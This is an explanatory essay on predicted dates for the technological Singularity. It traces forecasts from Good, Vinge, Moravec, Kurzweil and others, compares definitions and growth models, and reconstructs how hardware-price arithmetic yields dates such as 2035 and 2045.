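# Near-term dates for the technological Singularity, and why people look for it in the near future

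## What does it mean to date the Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change goes beyond what people can control or foresee, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists, futurists and company heads have predicted the year it will happen. Many of the predicted years fall within a few decades of the forecast, and 2035 appears repeatedly.

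Predicted dates for the Singularity are hard to compare because writers may use "the Singularity" to mean different events, and they give their dates in different forms: a single year, a span of years, or a year plus a probability. A reader needs to know both the event and the form to tell whether two forecasts conflict.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no value, as when a formula divides by zero. Its use for human history goes back to *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He described the conversation in a single sentence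 that gave no date and did not mention thinking machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

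Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted both men in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind. Vinge's own contribution was the idea that the event limits foresight. Science-fiction writers, whose work depends on extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

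### Nine meanings

The meanings kept multiplying. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine in the literature:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it;
- self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- intelligence explosion: Good's loop;
- emergence of superintelligence: someone creates a smarter-than-human mind, whether or not a loop follows;
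- prediction horizon: Vinge's wall;
- phase transition: a new form of organisation takes over, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity;
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis changes the rules;
- inflexion point: technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the Singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow;
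- infinite progress: some rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time, which few if any people find plausible.

Some of these are closely related, while others describe opposite trends. A date for the inflexion point marks the start of a slowdown, and it can lie in the past. One model that Sandberg describes, fitted to the history of physics, has its inflexion point in 1925.

Sandberg sorts the main uses into three groups: accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had drawn the same distinctions and noted that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but clash in their strong forms. In the strong version of accelerating change, technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when it will cross a given threshold. In the strong version of the prediction horizon,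 nobody can foresee anything after a superhuman mind arrives, much as nobody can foretell a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. If an intelligence explosion happens, progress speeds up to the pace of electronics and no longer follows the old curve. So anyone who extends today's hardware trend past smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion.

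Only the accelerating-change view of the Singularity comes with a method for producing dates. The intelligence-explosion and event-horizon views are claims about what follows the threshold, so the year has to come from another source. Vinge based his on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

### One forecast, two years

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the term, has two dates that people often confuse. By 2029 he expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He told Science Friday that he had also predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) for that year, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He dates the Singularity itself to 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he defines it as a merger in which people connect their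 brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and extend their minds many millions of times over. He bases both dates on long-run trends, above all the falling price of computation.

Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expects it around 2045, but they could agree on every event between now and 2045 and still give different dates because they define the Singularity differently. Kurzweil writes that an AI able to pass the Turing test, which he expects by 2029, will by then far exceed the best humans in most fields. That comes close to satisfying Vinge's definition, and 2029 is within Vinge's range. Conversely, two people who both say 2035 may be predicting different things, if one means a machine that can do any office job and the other means the end of predictable history.

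In 2026 several company heads dated the Singularity to the present. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk posted much the same thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded in May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of them had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger of brains with AI, and a future nobody can foresee, and concluded that we had not reached the Singularity under any of them.

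Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did define the Singularity when he addressed an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes it as a period in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology, so that people struggle to keep up. His best evidence was that AI systems had helped settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. By that definition, it is reasonable to say that the Singularity began in 2026, but by Kurzweil's it plainly did not, since nobody's cortex is connected to the cloud.

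The Singularity may also not happen at an identifiable moment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Shivam cites, compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may cross the boundary without noticing. If he is right, even people who agree on a definition could argue for years about whether the date has passed.

### Four events that get dated

Most published dates for the Singularity refer to one of four events. The most common is human-level AI, or AGI, a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Kurzweil, for example, predicts AGI for 2029.

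Superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, is a higher bar than human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole, but that phrase leaves the length of the gap open. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or the production of chips. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so superintelligence could follow human-level AI closely if better software is enough to sustain the explosion, but would come later if the explosion has to wait for new factories.

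Other forecasts concern explosive economic growth. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of world output with three eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. In Hanson's model of an economy where machines can replace human workers, the doubling time drops to months. The model requires only machines about as capable as people, not superintelligence, partly because manufacturers can build more machines on demand, while people take years to grow up. Explosive growth could therefore arrive before any superhuman mind does. It could also arrive late, if factories and laws are slow to adapt. Forecasters have to specify how fast growth must be to count as explosive.

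The remaining date comes from an equation. Some growth formulas, when a researcher fits them to past data, rise to infinity in a definite year. That year can look like the most exact of these forecasts, but judging it requires distinguishing two kinds of growth.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years, about a thousand after twenty, and roughly a million billion after a century. That is enormous but finite, and the quantity remains finite at every later date.

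Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

| Doublings | Size | Years needed if exponential | Years needed if hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
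| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

The hyperbolic sizes follow the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start. The twentieth doubling ends about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity.

The two cases differ in an exponent. Let *X* be a stock of knowledge that grows each year at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, twice the knowledge grows twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and *X* becomes infinite in a finite time. The four-year example has φ = 2. A small error in φ can move the forecast by centuries. With the same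 two-year first doubling, *X* becomes infinite after about 30 years if φ is 1.1, after about 290 years if φ is 1.01, and never if φ is 1.

Shrinking doubling times do not always produce a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. If successive doublings took 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, ... years, the total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would never become infinite. Doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves roughly like this. Sandberg notes that Kurzweil thought the evidence might support this kind of growth, and tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

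Kurzweil says that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that exponential growth "does not imply infinity", so his curve alone does not give a year. He writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but an exponential has no such part. The bend people see on a chart moves when someone rescales the vertical axis. To get a year, a forecaster has to add a threshold that does not come from the curve, such as an estimate of the computing power of a brain.

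A hyperbolic growth formula reaches infinity in a specific year, though hardly anyone expects the real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, whose equations also become infinite in places. Those infinities mark the limit of the theory, which remains useful elsewhere. On this reading, the growth formula must stop describing the world by that year at the latest. It may well stop earlier, and it doesn't describe what comes next.

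### A year, a range or a median

Kurzweil names single years, qualified with "around", while Vinge gave a range. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, so Vinge specified calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't say how unlikely he thought those outcomes were. A one-in-twenty chance for each would make him 90 percent confident in the range, while a one-in-five chance for each would make him only 60 percent confident. He also didn't give a best guess, so treating the midpoint as his would be the reader's own assumption.

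A forecaster can also state a probability and a deadline. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. More recently, Clark estimated a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That event is specific enough to check, but it is different from the Singularity, which Clark says has already begun.

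Surveys and forecasting sites mostly use the median date, the year by which a person or a group gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. Two forecasters can share a median of 2035 and still disagree widely. One might give 10 percent by 2032 and 90 percent by 2039, while the other might give 25 percent by 2029 and a 30 percent chance that the event never happens. If it had not happened by 2060, only the first would be very surprised. A group's median can also hide disagreement among its members. Five people who answer 2028, 2029, 2035, 2070 and 2100 have a median of 2035.

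If the Singularity has not happened by the forecast year, that may be only weak evidence against the forecast. At the end of 2026, a forecaster might give it a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2035 because she thinks every year carries the same risk, about 7.4 percent. If it has not happened by then, she has seen an outcome to which she gave even odds. With the same yearly risk, her new median is the end of 2044. Her date has moved nine years later without any change in her opinion, since in 2026 she already gave a one in four chance that the event would come after 2044 or not at all.

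## Which dates have been published, and what became of them?

I. J. Good published four different forecasts in eleven years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found the earliest in a 1959 report while checking famous AI predictions against their original texts. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, named a single year, 1978, and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave a central date with ten years on either side. Muehlhauser quotes that date as "c. 1994", while AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015),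 a catalogue of forecasts that come with reasons, has 1993. With either date, the range had ended by the end of 2004.

Good offered the 1978 date tentatively, "for what it is worth", and added that people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". Much like the chatbots of the early 2020s, such machines would search huge stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people.

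### The first AI researchers

Two founders of AI research were as hopeful as Good. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But Simon went on to predict that in 1980 people would still do the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser is not sure that Simon meant human-level AI.

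The most extreme date of the period is doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so what he expected in 1970 remains uncertain.

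After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Many had learned from the first round of forecasts. The next dates came mostly from people who tracked the price of computers.

### Dates from computer prices

The roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, thought AI researchers' computers were far too slow for the job. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that they were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy a human-equivalent machine around 1988. If software kept pace, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then. Fifteen years later, one would cost about as much as a pocket calculator.

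David Waltz, an AI scientist, allowed more time for software. In 1988, according to AI Impacts, he expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might follow twenty years later, in 2037.

Vinge also relied on hardware for his window of 2005 to 2030. In August 1992, the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which gives a similar window of 2002 to 2032.

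Also in 1993, Eder argued for a date of 2035 in *Re: The Singularity*, using a hardware projection and a curve of human population growth. No other entry in AI Impacts' list names exactly 2035, though several fall within a few years of it.

Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that a singularity would occur in 2021. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century, by about 2033. Since at least 2005, Kurzweil has kept to his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In 2007, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss expected human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking needlessly hard routes.

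At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AGI would arrive in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). The most likely year was 2025 and the average was 2028, and Legg was 90 percent confident that such AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

In the table, "missed" means that the last year the forecaster named has gone by without the event.

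| Forecaster | Year stated | Date named | Event meant | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | about 1972 to 1989 | a really useful artificial brain | missed |
| Simon | 1960 | by 1980 | machines capable of any human work | missed |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | machines that set off an explosion in science | missed |
| Good | 1965 | by 2000, more likely than not | ultraintelligent machine | missed |
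| Minsky | 1967 | within a generation | AI "substantially solved" | missed |
| Good | 1970 | 1993 or 1994, give or take a decade | ultraintelligent machine | missed |
| Moravec | 1978 | about 1988, if software kept pace | machines that think as well as people | missed |
| Waltz | 1988 | about 2037 | human-level AI | open |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | greater-than-human intelligence | open |
| Eder | 1993 | 2035 | the Singularity | open |
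| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | the Singularity | missed |
| Bostrom | 1997 | by about 2033 | superintelligence | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 to 2024 | 2029 | human-level AI | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 to 2024 | 2045 | merger of people with AI | open |
| Voss | 2007 | by 2017, probably by 2012 | human-level AI | missed |
| Legg | 2009 | 2018 to 2036, most likely 2025 | roughly human-level AGI | most likely year gone, range open |
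| Legg | 2025 | one to five years, probably about two | "minimal AGI" | open |
| Altman, Musk | 2026 | already here | "the singularity", undefined | nothing to check |
| Clark | 2026 | by the end of 2028, above 60 percent | an AI model fully trains its successor | open |

### Why the early dates failed

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains how his date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. In 1974 he put the brain's power at a trillion operations per second and estimated that an Apollo-scale project could match it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. Nobody started such a project. He later raised his estimate for the brain to 10 trillion operations per second, and then to 100 trillion. He also stopped assuming a giant budget, and his 2030 date is for a $1,000 personal computer.

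These two changes explain nearly all of the delay. By Moravec's figures, the cost of computing was falling about a hundredfold per decade, so needing a hundred times more computing power to match the brain adds only ten years. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds a little over thirty. The price trend held up well and even accelerated in the 1990s, but his guess about how much someone would be willing to pay was wrong.

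AI researchers had been spending less and less on each machine. Moravec, quoted by Bostrom, recalled that the field used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so for decades AI programs ran at about a million operations per second. Bostrom compares that to the brainpower of an insect and concludes that the early researchers could not have succeeded, however good their ideas were.

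But faster hardware was not enough. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 260 trillion operations per second, well above Moravec's highest figure for the brain. Bostrom had predicted that computers would pass that figure between 2004 and 2008, so this part of his forecast was correct. But in a postscript that month, he noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

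His paper had also supposed that by about 2012 neuroscientists might know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy it. At the end of 2009 Legg, who was then working among neuroscientists at University College London, found their knowledge of learning from rewards encouraging, but he expected their work on the cortex to be of little use to AI designers for at least another five years.

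Yudkowsky's predicted date of 2021 was also based on hardware, together with a simple model of machines that improve their own hardware. The failed prediction counts against that calculation more than against his later views, since he has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

### What would settle the open dates

Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030. He gave no test for greater-than-human intelligence, and exam results alone are not enough to establish it. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet he clearly did not believe that the Singularity had happened. He called its essence an "intellectual runaway", in which superhuman minds drive progress much faster than people can and create still more intelligent minds in ever less time.

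By that standard the outcome is still undecided. AI systems now help to settle decades-old mathematical problems, which puts them ahead of nearly everyone in part of one field. On a generous reading, that might already fulfil Vinge's prediction. A stricter reading would require machines to outperform people across most intellectual work, and progress to speed up as a result. Four years is a short time for that, but it is conceivable.

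Vinge also said that if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further improvements needed. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off on that schedule. Blue Gene/L in 2005 was more than 170 times as fast as the best supercomputer of December 1997, a doubling roughly every 13 months. Vinge could still be wrong in a way he did not describe, if hardware keeps improving through 2030 and no Singularity follows.

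Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test and that AGI will arrive by 2029, but he could be right about the Turing test and wrong about AGI. A machine could converse well enough to fool the judges and still be unable to run a laboratory or manage a building project for a year. He has a public bet on the Turing test prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

Kurzweil's 2045 date is harder to meet than Vinge's or Bostrom's because it requires people to have connected their brains to the cloud. If a company built a superintelligence in 2032 and people stayed as they are, the date Bostrom argued for in 1997 would have been right, Vinge's would have been off by about two years, and Kurzweil's Singularity would not have happened.

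Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must far outdo people in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so success in mathematics alone would not be enough. He never said that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2033, and in 2008 he added that he gave this less than a 50 percent chance. He explained that he had deliberately written "the case for" it and that someone could also make a case against.

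Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had arrived when it did, which makes his forecast hard to score. In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90 percent sure of his range when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that this was quite likely a selection bias. His range has ten years left to run, so Shulman's doubt remains unresolved.

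### Company heads in 2026

Some people who run AI companies no longer put the Singularity in the future. Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was in its foothills, and Altman and Musk said in July that it was already under way. These statements don't define the Singularity, so no later event could prove them wrong, and they cannot be counted as hits or misses.

Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a short profile, reports that Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" was one to five years away, and probably about two. He means an AI that no longer fails at cognitive tasks where we would be surprised to see a person fail. His next level is full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including feats like inventing new physics, and the level above that is superintelligence.

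The profile presents this as the forecast he made in 2009, unchanged for sixteen years. The year is the same, but he may now be predicting an easier event. In 2009 he wrote of "roughly human level AGI" without dividing it into tiers, and minimal AGI is the easiest of the three tiers to reach. By his own account, the event did not come in 2025, the year he had once thought most likely.

Clark's forecast that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 is the easiest of these to check, though a company could dispute what "fully" means if its engineers still approved the budget or chose the data.

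### What a missed date is evidence against

The table contains many misses, but how strongly they suggest that the next date will be wrong too depends on whether the forecasts were independent. Suppose that five forecasters each give the event a 60 percent chance by some date, and all five dates pass without it. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of this was about 1 percent (0.4⁵), which suggests that such forecasters are badly overconfident. If all five relied on the same guess about the brain, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of five misses could be as high as 40 percent.

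The nine misses in the table are closer to two or three ideas that several people tried than to nine separate experiments. Four of the misses are Good's. Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil all projected the growth of computer power, and both Vinge and Bostrom cited Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power.

One of those ideas, that software will soon follow once the hardware exists, has done badly enough to count against later forecasts that reuse it. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the best supercomputers were powerful enough in 2005, but human-level AI did not arrive in the following decade. In 2012, according to AI Impacts, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter still expected it not much later than the 2030s, partly because he believed that software would not lag far behind hardware. In 2015 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, gave software a 50 percent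 chance of following within ten years of sufficient hardware, and gave human-level AI the same chance of arriving by 2040. Neither forecast has failed, but each needs either a higher estimate of the computing power required or a reason to expect a shorter delay than the one after 2005.

Bostrom argued in 1997 that AI's past failure was no argument against its future success, because the cause of the failure, weak hardware, was about to disappear. A failure with a known cause is indeed weak evidence about what will happen once that cause is gone, but removing one obstacle may reveal another. Weak hardware was a real obstacle, but better hardware did not produce human-level AI on its own.

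It also matters whether careful people could have foreseen the early misses. Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed in the 1960s. If he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mainly with optimists like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their hopes. After more than 40 hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have sided with the doubters.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed then. Two years later he pointed out that artificial neural networks then had at most a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the brain had about ten billion. He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

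Shannon was right for specific reasons, but such reasons can stop applying. Machines now routinely recognise patterns and translate languages using very large neural networks. Someone who doubts a date in the 2030s has to find a present weakness that will last that long, rather than rely on Shannon's list.

A forecaster can also correctly predict an event but get its date badly wrong. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley hoped for machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once listed these hopes among predictions that had aged poorly, but 37 years later he conceded that they had aged well.

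## How does computer power lead to 2035?

In the 1990s, 2035 was already the usual guess for the start of the Singularity among the extropians, a loose group of technology enthusiasts centered on *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a copy of the group's FAQ that an editor updated until 2011, gives about 2035 as the "most common guess." The FAQ uses "Singularity" for the period when technology advances fastest, before physical limits slow it down. Its strongest argument for the date is a short calculation from computer prices.

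### The FAQ's calculation

A human brain has about 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons. Each has about 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and fires at most about 1,000 times a second. If each firing sends one bit across each of the neuron's synapses, the brain handles at most about 10¹¹ × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10¹⁷ bits per second.

A 1998 PC chip ran at 300 MHz and worked on 64 bits at a time, so it handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. The FAQ compares the brain with a hundred PCs because that many cost about as much as hiring one engineer. Together they handled about 2 × 10¹² bits per second, roughly 1/50,000 of the brain's rate.

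Computing power per dollar had been doubling "every two years or so" since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. At that rate, sixteen doublings would take 32 years and multiply it by about 65,000, which is enough to close the gap. After that, an employer could buy a brain's worth of raw computing for the price of an engineer, and the world's total supply of brainpower, human and machine, would begin to rise sharply.

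But 1998 plus 32 is 2030, not the 2035 printed above the calculation. To get 2035 from the same brain estimate, computing per dollar would have to double every two years and four months, or the buyer would have to buy only 14 PCs instead of a hundred. The five-year difference is well within what "or so" allows. The extropians probably had 2035 first and added the arithmetic later, or someone updated the arithmetic in 1998 and left the old date unchanged.

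### Where 2035 came from

Eder's 1993 post is the earliest argument for exactly 2035 in AI Impacts' list, and extropians could easily find Eder's ideas. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, recommended an introduction by Eder. Sandberg's page of links, *The Singularity*, listed a text by Eder alongside the extropians' own answer on timing.

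In October 1997 Yudkowsky, writing from memory because he had lent out his books, gave a different origin for the 2035 date. He wrote that Hans Moravec had made the first calculation for human-equivalent AI, in about 1980 or perhaps 1984, and that the result was 2035. Hal Finney (1997) quoted this in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* and replied that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave dates of before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer with enough power and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer.

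Moravec's own account of his forecasts doesn't support Yudkowsky's memory either. Moravec recalls that by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer as powerful as a brain in about twenty years, provided that people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into their work. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine as powerful as a brain by 2020 or 2030. He came nearest to 2035 in a June 1993 essay, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), where he expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040. The middle of that range is 2035, so Yudkowsky may have attached a later forecast to an earlier calculation, but that is a guess.

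It is unclear whether Eder was the first to name 2035 or took it from someone else. The FAQ does not name anyone who had made the "most common guess" or explain how it was identified as the most common. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* similarly mentions 2035 as a year "sometimes estimated" for the point beyond which nobody can foresee anything useful. These mentions should not count as separate estimates, because the date was circulating in a small community whose members read one another.

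### Changing the assumptions

The FAQ's result depends on the brain's computing power, the amount of hardware someone will buy, and the doubling time. The brain estimate is the least certain. A thousand firings a second is a peak rate, as the FAQ acknowledges, and neurons usually fire far more slowly. If they fire once a second on average, the brain handles a thousand times fewer bits. That removes ten doublings, or 20 years, and machines would have matched the brain by about 2010.

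Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from how much computing it takes to match a piece of nervous tissue that scientists understand well, rather than by counting signals. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimates that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

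This method measures useful work rather than counting every synaptic event. But it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and nobody had a comparable measurement for the parts that plan or reason. The estimate also depends on how the retina's figure is scaled up. In 1993 Moravec started from the same billion operations for the retina but got only 10 trillion for the brain, because he scaled by the number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, arguing that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

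Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second and notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower, which is where Moravec's figure lies.

The table applies the FAQ's method to these estimates, starting from the PCs of 1998. It counts one instruction or calculation per clock cycle and doesn't round the number of doublings, so the FAQ's own inputs give 2029 instead of 2030.

| Brain's computing power | Hardware bought | Doubling time | Shortfall in 1998 | Year hardware catches up |
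|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, 10¹⁷ bits per second | 100 PCs | 2 years | 52,000 times | 2029 |
| FAQ, but neurons fire once a second | 100 PCs | 2 years | 52 times | 2009 |
| FAQ | 100 PCs | 3 years | 52,000 times | 2045 |
| FAQ | 100 PCs | 1 year | 52,000 times | 2014 |
| FAQ | 1 PC | 2 years | 5.2 million times | 2043 |
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ instructions per second | 100 PCs | 2 years | 3,300 times | 2021 |
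| Moravec | 1 PC | 2 years | 330,000 times | 2035 |
| Kurzweil, 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 100 PCs | 2 years | 330,000 times | 2035 |

Two rows happen to give exactly 2035. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times Moravec's, but the buyer in Kurzweil's row also has a hundred times as many computers, so the differences cancel out. Neither man used these inputs. Someone who wanted a date of 2014, 2035 or 2045 could find reasonable assumptions that lead to it.

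A longer doubling time delays the date in proportion to the size of the gap. At three years per doubling instead of two, the FAQ's calculation gives a date about 16 years later. Finney expected such a slowdown. In 1997 he doubted that performance per dollar would double another five times in ten years, because he saw no commercial replacement for silicon on the way. Moravec found that computing per dollar had recently doubled every year for a decade, so he expected a brain-equivalent personal computer sooner than the table shows. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicts that the necessary hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

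Moravec turned out to be closer. In 2020 the chip maker Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3090, for about $1,500. It could perform about 36 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵ bits. A hundred PCs with one card each would have reached the FAQ's 10¹⁷ ten years earlier than it predicted. The comparison favors the cards, which reach that speed only on work that they can split into many parallel pieces, though the brain works in parallel too.

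By the FAQ's measure, an employer in 2020 could buy computing power equal to a brain's for roughly the cost of an engineer, but no employer could buy a machine that did an engineer's job. Defending 2035 with the FAQ's argument therefore requires either a larger estimate of the brain's computing power or a reason why software should take about fifteen years to catch up with hardware.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

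Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is later because he sets a far higher threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book from its figures:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, the equivalent of ten brains.
2. The world will by then spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
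3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so the machines made in one year will match the whole of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

Kurzweil places the Singularity at the last step. He thinks that matching humanity in the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough, but he gives no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion times humanity. AI Impacts finds it hard to see why producing another humanity's worth of computing every year would not already be disruptive. Kurzweil's figures would put the Singularity in the early 2030s if the threshold were parity with humanity, and about five years later if it were a thousand times humanity.

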